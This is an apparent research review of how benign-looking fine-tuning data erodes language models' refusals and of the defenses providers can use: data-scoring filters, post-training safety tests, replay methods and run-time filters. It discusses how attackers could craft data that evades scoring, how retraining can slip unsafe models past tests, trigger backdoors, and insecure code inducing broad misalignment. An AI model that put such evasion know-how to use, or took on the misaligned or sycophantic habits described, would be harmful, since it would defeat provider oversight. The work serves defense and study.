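The judge model probably flagged too few examples to fill its 20% quota, which may explain why it looks weak in this comparison. It gave each example a whole-number score from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. This process removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of six quite different subsets, covering math, code and tables. Random tie-breaking among examples with the lowest score would produce such uniform rates. If that is what happened, the judge's scores selected only about 5% of the dataset, and the rest of the 20% was selected at random.

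It is fairer to compare the filters at a smaller quota. With 5% of the data removed, the attack success rate for the small Llama model was 36.3% after filtering by the judge and 35.0% after filtering by gradient, a difference well within the margin of error. The gradient filter's advantage appears at 20%, where removing more examples still helped. At 40% it no longer helped, and the rate was 39.0%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that filters eventually start to remove data that supports safety.

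SafeTulu lost a good deal of data that looks protective. The filter removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak, a subset that includes refusals of harmful requests, and one of the removed examples is a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. The score compares examples only with unsafe answers and does not subtract their similarity to refusals. It is surprising that this simpler score did better, because He and colleagues found that leaving out the refusals could reverse their ranking. Reddy and colleagues used far more reference answers than He and colleagues did, and whole replies instead of the first ten tokens, but they did not test which difference mattered.

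Reddy and colleagues also looked for patterns in what the filter removed. In one math subset, examples with error messages from failed code were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples as among the rest. In another subset, simple requests to write a Python function were 1.74 times as common among the removed examples. The filter also removed word problems that carry quantities through a story more often than problems solved with algebra. They call these patterns suggestive because they did not train on each type separately.

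The experiment shows that a gradient score can find data whose removal makes models harder to attack. It doesn't show how much of the damage from fine-tuning the filter prevents, because it doesn't include results for the models before fine-tuning. The tests also didn't measure how often the models answer plainly worded harmful requests, which is the usual measure in studies of fine-tuning on harmless data.

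### Insecure code and misbehavior elsewhere

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients could connect insecure code to the broad misbehavior it causes. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from each of two models that other researchers had trained on insecure code. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers.

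They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5.

| Model that computed the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After, own harmful answers | After, the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

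The Mistral result is strong, and it barely weakens when the harmful answers come from Qwen. In the opposite direction, the score fails badly, with an AUC of 0.247, meaning that the secure example scored higher about three quarters of the time.

The column for the models before training matters most to a provider, and both of its figures are close to chance. The link became clear only after a model had started to misbehave, and even then it was weak in Qwen. On this evidence, the method could help trace the cause of misbehavior after training but would not have flagged the insecure code in advance. SafeTulu shows that advance screening can work for other data, perhaps because unsafe answers are more directly connected to a loss of refusals than to flaws in code.

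### A compliance direction instead of gradients

DataShield, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, scores examples by the model's internal states and needs no gradients. It starts from 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Subtracting the model's average state during the refusals from its average state during the harmful answers gives a compliance direction $v$, which DataShield scales to length 1. The score of a training example is

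$$s = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big) \cdot v$$

where $h(y')$ is the average state during the answer in the training file and $h(y)$ is the average state during the answer that the model would have given by itself. If the model's own answer has a projection of 1.0 onto the compliance direction and the answer in the file has 2.5, the score is 1.5. DataShield makes this comparison at the layer where harmful answers and refusals are easiest to tell apart.

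Zhang and colleagues use the model's state at the last token of the request, because generating the model's own answer to every request would be slow. In a check on seven datasets, the average score of a dataset rose with GPT-4's rating of how compliant its answers were, with correlations above 0.9. Agreement between averages is only weak evidence that the shortcut works for individual examples. Scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples this way took half an hour on one processor, compared with three and a half hours for He and colleagues' gradient method.

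Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-ranked Dolly examples raised its attack success rate from 12.8% to 91.0%, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples reduced it to 2.0%. However, some of the highest-ranked examples were not entirely innocent, including one that explained how to fake a fever to get out of school.

Removing high-scoring examples from a larger file is closer to what a provider would do. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from each dataset and removed the highest-scoring 20%. The table gives the attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests.

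| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 examples | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

(The table omits Qwen with Dolly. Its unfiltered results are identical on three tests to another method's results for Llama-3, which suggests a copying error.)

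Filtering helped every time, but only the first model came close to its original safety. Training Llama-3 on the remaining 80% of Dolly still caused most of the safety loss, so the risk in that dataset doesn't come only from a small group of bad examples. Zhang and colleagues did not include a comparison with a random 20% removed, so part of the improvement might be due to training on less data.

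DataShield's score seems well suited to the reworded requests in *Safety Offset Learning*. A model refuses many of those requests on its own, but the training file contains answers to them, so the difference between $h(y')$ and $h(y)$ should be large. This prediction comes from the formula, and the shortcut might weaken it.

### Tracing behavior to preference data

Gradient scores and DataShield both start from a known kind of bad behavior. The interpretability company Goodfire tried to predict what a model would learn from a dataset without choosing a behavior first. It studied preference training, in which each example contains two answers to the same request and the model learns to favor the one marked as preferred.

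Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They grouped related features, measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen those features. The prediction matched the actual changes closely for features across the whole dataset ($R^2 = 0.9$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and less closely for features tied to a particular kind of request ($R^2 = 0.58$).

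The main dataset was Dolci, which the research institute Ai2 built for its OLMo models. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, Dolci has about 260,000 pairs, and training on them made models more likely to answer harmful requests. In its September 2026 account of the work, Ai2 says Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged compliance. Many of these requests presented the harm as fiction.

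A careful reader could object to such pairs, so this is not a case of harmless-looking data stripping safety behavior. It does show how an unintended lesson can go unnoticed among hundreds of thousands of examples. The method also found a group of pairs that taught the model to write stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior nobody would have thought to test for.

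Finding the examples was easier than undoing their effect. Bhalla and colleagues compared removing data with changing the training reward to stop favoring the unwanted concept. Only changing the reward fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without causing needless refusals. Their best method gave a statistically reliable improvement in only one of four narrower behaviors, which included flattering people who hold odd theories about physics.

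Rosser and Lee had even less success with removal. In 2026, they fine-tuned an OLMo model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven of the resulting habits, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, internal states, a probe and a judge model, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For six of the habits, this generally worked no better than removing random examples. The rankings did find examples that the seventh habit, refusing harmful requests, depended on. But those examples taught the model to refuse, so the result doesn't show that a filter can find examples that teach a model to stop refusing.

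They also ran a test in which they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause broad misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary ones. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Removal method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
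| Internal states | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC needed the most compute but did little better than chance at preventing misalignment. The judge did best because reckless financial advice is visible in the text. It would lose that advantage on examples whose text contains nothing objectionable. Counting the risky examples a method removes isn't enough to measure how well it prevents misalignment. Ranking by internal states removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but halved the rate of misaligned answers, so the two methods must have missed different risky examples.

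### Why most flagged examples may be harmless

Even an accurate score produces mostly false alarms when damaging examples are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 examples in a file are damaging, and that a filter catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It flags 800 damaging examples and 9,900 harmless ones, so the share of flagged examples that are damaging is

$$\frac{800}{800 + 9{,}900} \approx 7.5\%$$

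For half of the flagged examples to be damaging, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

The filter in this example is better than the ones in the insecure-code experiment. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93. Under the same assumption, the measured AUCs would give these results:

| AUC | Damaging examples caught | Share of flagged examples that are damaging |
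|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 800 | 7.5% |
| 0.865 | about 610 | 5.8% |
| 0.604 | about 180 | 1.8% |

How much this matters depends on whether the flagged examples are deleted or reviewed by people. Deleting 10,700 of 100,000 examples may barely reduce the model's ability, since SafeTulu lost twice that share with hardly any effect. Human review would work poorly because a reviewer would read about 13 examples for each damaging one and would have no way to recognize it, since all of them look harmless.

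The filter in this case also misses 200 damaging examples. In He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a model on 100 such examples and nothing else removed many of its refusals. It is unclear how much damage 200 would do among nearly 90,000 others.

The filter is more useful when a customer has written the whole file. If all 1,000 examples are damaging, it flags about 800, compared with about 100 in a harmless file of the same size. The provider could then judge the file as a whole without deciding which examples are to blame. But false-alarm rates vary by subject. The filter that produced SafeTulu removed 7.9% of one math subset and 31.9% of a subset of general instructions. So a provider would need to know the normal rate for each kind of customer, and an unusual but honest file could still look suspicious.

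### Scores that an attacker knows about

Most of these tests used data that nobody had designed to evade detection. *Follow the Gradient* states this directly for both the insecure code and the damaging examples in Tulu 3. Goodfire did plant examples in 5% of the data to make the model mention goblins, and found that it could largely prevent the habit. Rosser and Lee planted bad financial advice. In both cases the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the planted examples were not disguised.

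An attacker who knows the scoring rule and has a similar open model can compute the scores too. This helps the attacker only where the score differs from an example's real effect, which it does in several ways. If the score were perfect, any change that lowered it would also reduce the damage.

An example's score can differ from its actual effect partly because a provider computes the score before training, while the effect depends on weights that change at every step. In the two-weight illustration of Springer and colleagues' theory, a score based on the first gradient would be exactly zero, although further training weakens safety.

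The choice of reference answers also limits these methods. When He and colleagues replaced illegal activities with hate speech in their reference set, their method selected different and less damaging examples. *Where do LLM values come from* describes a similar limit, that predicting a dataset's hidden effects requires knowing what kind of behavior to test for. For example, the method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) correctly predicted that a dataset would increase one model's preference for pandas, while keyword and meaning-based checks found nothing. However, it predicted a rate of 23.2%, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%.

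An attacker who wants to strip a chat model's safety behavior has to make harmful answers more likely, and the defender can collect such answers in advance. Defenders of image classifiers lack this advantage because an attacker may want to change the label of any one picture, and they can't guess which.

The choice of reference model also matters, because a provider may score data with a small model to save compute and then train a large one. SafeTulu shows that this can work across model families, since it used Qwen3-0.6B to choose the data for all four models. But it doesn't always work, as the failed transfer from Mistral's answers to Qwen's gradients shows.

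*Safety Offset Learning* provides some indirect evidence from prepared data. Rewording the requests made the overall weight changes hardly any closer to those from openly harmful data, even though the reworded requests did far more damage than the originals. A score based on the overall direction of the update would therefore have done little to distinguish the two versions. A score focused on particular layers might do better.

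Methods for finding damaging examples can also help create them. Koh and Liang used their influence formula to alter training images, and with ten altered images per target they changed the classifier's answer on all but one of 591 test images. They noted that the changes were invisible in the images but large in the network's representation, where a defender might detect them. Later research on image backdoors showed that attackers who plan for such detectors can evade them. There seems to be no equivalent published test of gradient scores or DataShield on data designed to remove refusals while keeping its scores low.

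A fair test would give the attacker the scoring rule, a model similar to the defender's, and a description of the reference answers, but not the answers. The defender would set the threshold in advance, using non-malicious files on subjects typical of real customers. The attacker's examples would have to look harmless to human readers and still weaken refusals after the filter had removed the examples it flagged. Researchers would then train models on the filtered file and on a copy with the same number of examples removed at random, repeat the training several times, and test the models on kinds of harm missing from the reference set. They would need to do this both for a customer who writes the whole file and for an outsider who contributes a small part of it, because a threshold that works in one case may fail in the other.

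## Fine-tuning services and what they can do

A company that offers fine-tuning can do more than inspect the customer's file. It controls at least some of the training settings and can test the finished model before anyone uses it. Because the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can also filter both requests and answers.

### What providers check

OpenAI tests each customer's model after training. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the test covers 13 categories, including hate, threats, sexual content, violence, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts. If failures in any category exceed its preset threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible.

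The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test prompts, and it doesn't mention a comparison with the model before fine-tuning. A model can become much less safe and still stay under a fixed threshold. If the limit were 5% and the original model failed on 0.5% of prompts, a fine-tuned model that failed nine times as often would still pass. The GPT-4o-mini model that Fraser and colleagues trained on Dolly went through OpenAI's checks and could still produce worse hate speech than the original. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests as well.

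Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Its transparency note for the service describes extra steps to detect harmful content in both the training data and the tuned model's outputs, with thresholds that customers can't change. An older Microsoft document written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, explains how the steps work. Before training, a filter checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if the filter finds any above a set severity. After training, an automated tester simulates conversations with the model, and Microsoft withholds the model if its answers are harmful too often. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft makes the saved copy of the model available only after a safety evaluation.

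The data check can do little about benign-looking data. The model check is more useful because it tests the model's behavior, but its four categories don't include fraud or malware, two of the subjects on which Qi and colleagues found refusals most vulnerable.

Thinking Machines, an AI company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, gives customers more freedom by letting them use their own data, loss functions and training loops on its fine-tuning service, Tinker. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the host of such a service can still monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the company acknowledges that built-in safeguards may not survive later training, even ordinary training not intended as an attack. It offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits to work on this and related problems.

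Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids customers from removing safeguards for prohibited uses and makes them responsible for what they build. These terms give the company grounds to cut off an abuser, but they don't help a customer who has weakened a model's refusals without noticing. None of the three documents mentions testing each customer's model for safety.

The UK AI Security Institute study *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless-looking data could defeat the checks on OpenAI's live fine-tuning service.

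*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) suggests a more thorough check, in which an AI agent audits each fine-tuning job. In more than 1,400 audits, the best version of the agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Some of the malicious jobs it caught had passed both content moderation and safety tests. If 20 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would flag about 11 of them along with 100 harmless ones, which a small team could review.

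The false-alarm rate may differ for real customers, because the study repeatedly audited only five harmless fine-tuned models. The agent also had trouble with harmless fine-tuning that had accidentally weakened safety slightly, which is probably the most common case.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the service that Qi and colleagues and Fraser and colleagues used for their experiments. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products that the company is retiring, gives three dates:

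- On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On July 2, 2026, it also shut out organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs either.

OpenAI gives no reason for the withdrawal, so it isn't evidence that the company considers fine-tuning unsafe.

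Customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. A company that discovers in February 2027 that its tuned model has stopped refusing some harmful requests will therefore be able to keep using it but not retrain it through OpenAI. It could add a filter or a system prompt, or switch to another model. It will also need its own testing tools, since customers could run such tests on OpenAI's Evals platform, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026.

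The closure also limits research. OpenAI set October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the best-known experiments from 2023. After that date, outsiders can't repeat those experiments on the same model. Until January 6, 2027, existing customers can still test how the same data affects the service's newer models.

### What a clean test result proves

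Suppose a provider sends a fine-tuned model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate on such requests is $p$, and the requests are independent, it has a probability of $(1-p)^{300}$ of getting through without a failure. This probability falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

A model that fails more than about 1% of the time would therefore fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

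| Prompts, all refused | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 23 | 12.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row shows the case where a provider divides 300 prompts equally among 13 categories, leaving about 23 for each. A model that failed on 3% of harmful requests about self-harm would have about an even chance of a perfect score in that category. To lower the limit to 1% in every category, the provider would need about 3,900 prompts.

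Passing a test with a few failures is weaker evidence of safety than passing with none. Three failures in 300 give an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. Mistakes by the judge also raise the upper limit on the true rate. If the judge misses one in five harmful answers, 300 apparent refusals support a limit of about 1.2%.

The test prompts also need to be independent, and many collections contain near-copies. If the 300 prompts are really 30 requests, each in ten wordings that the model treats alike, the test is only about as informative as 30 prompts, and the limit is 9.5%. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 prompts, so if a customer retrains 20 times and each version is equally unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A customer who keeps adjusting the data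 until the model passes could get an unsafe model through this way without meaning to.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to requests like those tested. A perfect score on plainly worded English prompts would have been weak evidence about the safety of the Gemma model that became four times as compliant in Portuguese, or of audio models that answer spoken requests. It also would not rule out a trigger like the one in Souly and colleagues' models, because testing prompts without the trigger phrase, however many are used, puts no limit on what a model does when the phrase is present.

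### Adding safety examples

A provider can also change the training itself, most simply by mixing refusals into the customer's data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained three early open models on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, mostly refusals. Without the added examples, 44 of the 50 answers to malicious instructions that they checked by hand were unsafe. Harmfulness started to fall with 100 added examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. They summarize the result as a substantial improvement from adding 3% safety examples.

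Adding safety examples hardly affected standard benchmarks. With 2,000 of them, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% without them. But the benchmarks didn't measure overcaution, and that model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds.

The wording of the safety examples also mattered. When Bianchi and colleagues phrased the harmful requests in the training data as questions ("How do I...?"), the model was less likely to refuse harmful commands ("Write a guide to..."). A provider's safety examples therefore need to cover the ways its users are likely to phrase requests.

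These models had no prior safety training, so the experiment shows that a few examples can teach refusals, not that they can preserve refusals a model already has.

### Protecting refusals during training

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning if it is trained with methods from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without losing old ones. They first aligned a base version of Llama-2-7B with 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA on arithmetic, film-review classification or programming.

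The method that did best overall, dark experience replay (DER), stores a small set of harmful requests together with the aligned model's raw scores for each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty when the model's scores on those requests drift from the stored ones:

$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda \; \mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ are the current scores, $z$ are the stored ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The store held one safety example for every 20 customer examples.

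A-GEM uses the stored refusals differently. At each step it compares the gradient on the customer's data, $g_{\text{user}}$, with the gradient on the refusals, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their inner product is negative, the step would make refusals less likely, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{user}} \leftarrow g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

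With $g_{\text{user}} = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 1)$, the inner product is $-0.6$ and the corrected gradient is $(0.8, 0)$. Because A-GEM repeats the comparison throughout training, it can also respond to a conflict that is absent at the first step and develops later, as in Springer and colleagues' theory.

Two other methods need no stored refusals during fine-tuning. Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal states on the customer's examples close to those of the aligned model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters for safety and penalizes changes to the important ones. In each cell below, the first number is the attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning and the second is the score on the customer's task.

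| Method | Arithmetic | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 66.0%, 24.8% | 6.2%, 95.4% | 46.4%, 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5%, 22.0% | 0.7%, 94.4% | 0.5%, 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9%, 22.6% | 1.6%, 95.4% | 0.4%, 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7%, 20.4% | 2.1%, 94.5% | 4.3%, 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8% | 1.6%, 92.2% | 8.7%, 8.5% |

DER and A-GEM prevented nearly all of the loss. They lowered arithmetic accuracy by 2.8 and 2.2 percentage points, respectively, slightly more than the paper's figure of "less than 2", but with 500 test problems a difference of this size could be due to chance.

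Standard fine-tuning on arithmetic led to an unusually high attack success rate here, 66%. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on arithmetic rarely weakened refusals in commercial chat models. Refusals learned from 10,000 examples in a laboratory may be more fragile than those of a commercial model, so the methods had more damage to prevent than they would have in most real services.

### The price in needless refusals

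Alssum and colleagues repeated the tests after replacing 10% of the customer's data with openly harmful examples. They added three earlier defenses: SafeInstr, which mixes in refusals as Bianchi and colleagues did, Lisa, which also brings safety data into fine-tuning, and SafeLoRA, which constrains the LoRA update. They then checked some of the models on harmless requests that merely sound harmful. These are the results for arithmetic:

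| Method | Attack success rate | Problems solved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% | 21.4% | not tested |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4% | 23.0% | not tested |
| DER | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

Plain mixing achieved most of the benefit. DER improved on it by a few points, but the resulting model refused one in seven of the harmless requests. The comparison has no figure for the aligned model before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved excessive refusals that already existed rather than caused them. Either way, the result would not satisfy a customer who used the service to remove needless refusals.

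LwF seems to offer the best of both, but its figures need checking. On all three tasks, its attack success rates are the same with 10% harmful data as with harmless data, which suggests a copying error. When the harmful share rose to 20%, its attack success rate on arithmetic rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER.

Replay doesn't need much data. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate with DER only from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER also worked on two other models, with attack success rates of 7.1% for Mistral-7B and 4.0% for Gemma-2B, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% after standard fine-tuning.

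A content filter could catch the harmful examples in these tests. Nobody seems to have tested DER against the reworded requests from *Safety Offset Learning*. With those, the two parts of DER's loss would train the model toward conflicting responses on similar inputs, which could cause weak refusals, poor learning of the customer's data, or both.

### Limiting how the weights change

EWC did little for arithmetic and cut the programming score by more than half. With SafeLoRA, the attack success rate on film reviews was 72.4%, only slightly lower than with no defense. Both results are consistent with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that the weights behind refusals are also used for ordinary tasks, which makes it hard to protect refusals without obstructing those tasks.

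*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a limit based on the inputs to a layer instead. The method records those inputs while the aligned model processes harmful requests, finds the directions in which they hardly vary, and allows weight changes only along those directions. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and every harmful request produces an input whose second entry is zero. Changing only the second column of $W$ then does not affect the layer's output on those requests, but the layer can still learn from inputs whose second entry is not zero.

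In a real model the entries are small instead of zero, so the protection is approximate, and it covers only requests like those in the sample. The method computes the allowed directions once, before training. It also limits the model's internal states, which might catch some of what the fixed directions miss.

Other methods penalize changes in the model's predictions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports that when the data is harmful, a weak uniform penalty doesn't preserve refusals, and a strong one stops the model from learning the task. That is the argument for protecting only the few words on which refusals depend.

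Customers may also fine-tune the same model several times. OpenAI's service accepts a previously tuned model as a starting point, so small losses of safety could add up. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes SafeAnchor, a method that re-estimates the directions important for safety after each round and replays safety examples when it detects a loss. Within a single run, *ASCENT* (2026) suppresses the parts of an update that would weaken safety and recalibrates the model at intervals, aiming to make it safer than it was at the start.

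A provider could also use a backdoor for protection. BackdoorAlign puts a secret phrase in front of the safety examples during training, so the model associates the phrase with refusing harmful requests. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) notes that the secret phrase lowers performance on general tasks, and finds similar trade-offs between safety, usefulness and computation in many other defenses.

Li and colleagues tested defenses and attacks from different stages of fine-tuning against each other under the same conditions. They found that a defense built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and that its success depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already had safety training. So a provider would have to test a defense on its own models before relying on it.

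### Filters around the deployed model

A run-time filter is a separate model that checks requests before they reach the fine-tuned model and answers before they reach the user. The customer's training data doesn't change the filter. Microsoft applies such filters by default to all the models it hosts except audio models. They cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and attempts to override the model's instructions.

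Suppose the original model answers 2% of harmful requests, a fine-tuned version answers 40%, and the filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If these events are independent, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer past the filter is

$$0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.2\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.40 \times 0.10 = 4\%$$

The filter blocks most of the harm in both cases, but the fine-tuned model still produces 20 times as much. A provider that relied on the filter alone might not notice that its product had become much less safe.

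Filters also block some harmless answers. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, a customer with 100,000 ordinary requests a day loses 500 answers. A medical or security company would probably lose more because its normal work resembles what the filter is meant to block. Microsoft lets customers configure the filters for each deployment. This addresses the problem but also gives customers some control over a safeguard that is supposed to be independent of them.

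OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, classify text according to a written policy that the user supplies. OpenAI found that they beat the larger GPT-5 model with reasoning on an internal test that counted an answer as correct only if it was right under several policies at once. A company could use one to cover fraud or malware if the standard filters don't. If the company fine-tunes the model, it should test it again, since *When Safety Geometry Collapses* found that fine-tuning on harmless data can destroy a safety classifier too.

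### What a provider should do

**Providers can compare each tuned model with its starting point.** This is the most useful single step because it measures lost safety directly, whatever the cause, even when the data is innocent. The provider should run the same prompts on both models in the customer's language, with and without the system prompt the customer will use. If a customer has tuned a model several times, the provider should compare it with the provider's original model. The provider should also test every version the customer can deploy. OpenAI keeps usable copies from the last three passes through the data, and an earlier copy can be less safe than the final one because harmful output sometimes rises at first and then declines.

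A comparison also needs enough prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 3%, a provider needs about 760 prompts for each model if it treats the two sets of answers as independent. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce this number. Detecting a rise from 2% to 20% takes far fewer prompts.

**Services should screen the data by effect as well as by content.** Content filters are still worth running because openly harmful examples do the most damage and are the easiest to find. Scores like those used for SafeTulu and DataShield can add information about examples that look innocent, and unlike a search for outliers, they can work when the customer wrote the whole file. But they raise too many false alarms to justify rejecting a customer. If a file scores high, the service has good reason to test the resulting model more thoroughly, with more prompts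 and an auditing agent.

**Providers should keep run-time filters on.** These filters protect against failures that the comparison test missed, including those caused by triggers or kinds of requests that nobody thought to test. If a customer wants weaker filters, the provider could first require a better result on the test.

**Providers can limit the training settings and who can change them.** Gentle optimization settings prevent some of the damage with little downside, and LoRA usually does less harm than training all the weights. Microsoft already uses LoRA for its fine-tuning service. Replaying a small share of refusal examples during fine-tuning would be a sensible default, provided the customer can see how many harmless requests the model refuses afterward. Services like Tinker exist because researchers want to control these settings, so a provider may prefer to give full control only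 to vetted customers.

**Providers can keep records that make tracing possible.** If a tuned model proves unsafe, the provider needs the training file, the settings, the random seed, the test answers and ideally a few copies of the weights saved during training, which TracIn requires. With LoRA, each copy needs to contain only the small add-on. Privacy is the main objection. In its older document, Microsoft promises that the evaluation doesn't store training data and that the service logs only whether the model was deployable. That protects customers' secrets but leaves little to investigate later. The customer could instead hold the file while the provider keeps only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, to check later whether the file has changed.

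The records should include the version of the test, because without it neither the provider nor the customer can easily tell whether the model changed or the test did. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset had once produced a model that passed, but later produced one that failed, with the same settings and seed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem.

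### When customers can download the weights

Most of these measures depend on the provider's control of the servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of that control:

| Measure | Hosted service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | Provider | User, if at all |
| Limit training settings | Provider | Nobody |
| Test the tuned model | Provider and customer | User, if at all |
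| Filter requests and answers | Provider | User, if at all |
| Withdraw an unsafe model | Provider | Nobody |

A company that wants a safe model can manage well with downloaded weights. It can run the comparison test, replay refusals, compute gradients and add a filter, and it has more methods to choose from than a customer of a closed service. Downloaded weights are riskier than a closed service when users don't want these protections or don't know they need them. A license can forbid removing safeguards, but the model's publisher usually can't see whether anyone has done so.

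Developers of open-weight models therefore have to do their safety work before release. Thinking Machines says that refusals aren't a durable safeguard for such models. Before publishing the Inkling models, it fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and measured how much they could help with weapons and cyberattacks. It found that they provided no more help than existing open models and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. That conclusion depends on which models others have already published, and the company expects its assessment to change as its models approach the frontier.

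OpenAI also fine-tuned its gpt-oss-120b model adversarially before releasing the weights, to test whether a malicious user could push it past the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. The review was deliberately narrow, and OpenAI had the right to approve METR's public account of it under a nondisclosure agreement.

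Tests like these measure what a model can do once its refusals are gone, so the results don't depend on how a user removes the refusals. If the model can do something too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. According to Thinking Machines, leaving documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics out of the pretraining data reduced scores on tests of harmful capability in early experiments, without affecting unrelated abilities. A capable model might still work out some of the missing knowledge, and the method is less suited to preventing fraud or harassment, which require little knowledge beyond what a model learns from ordinary text.
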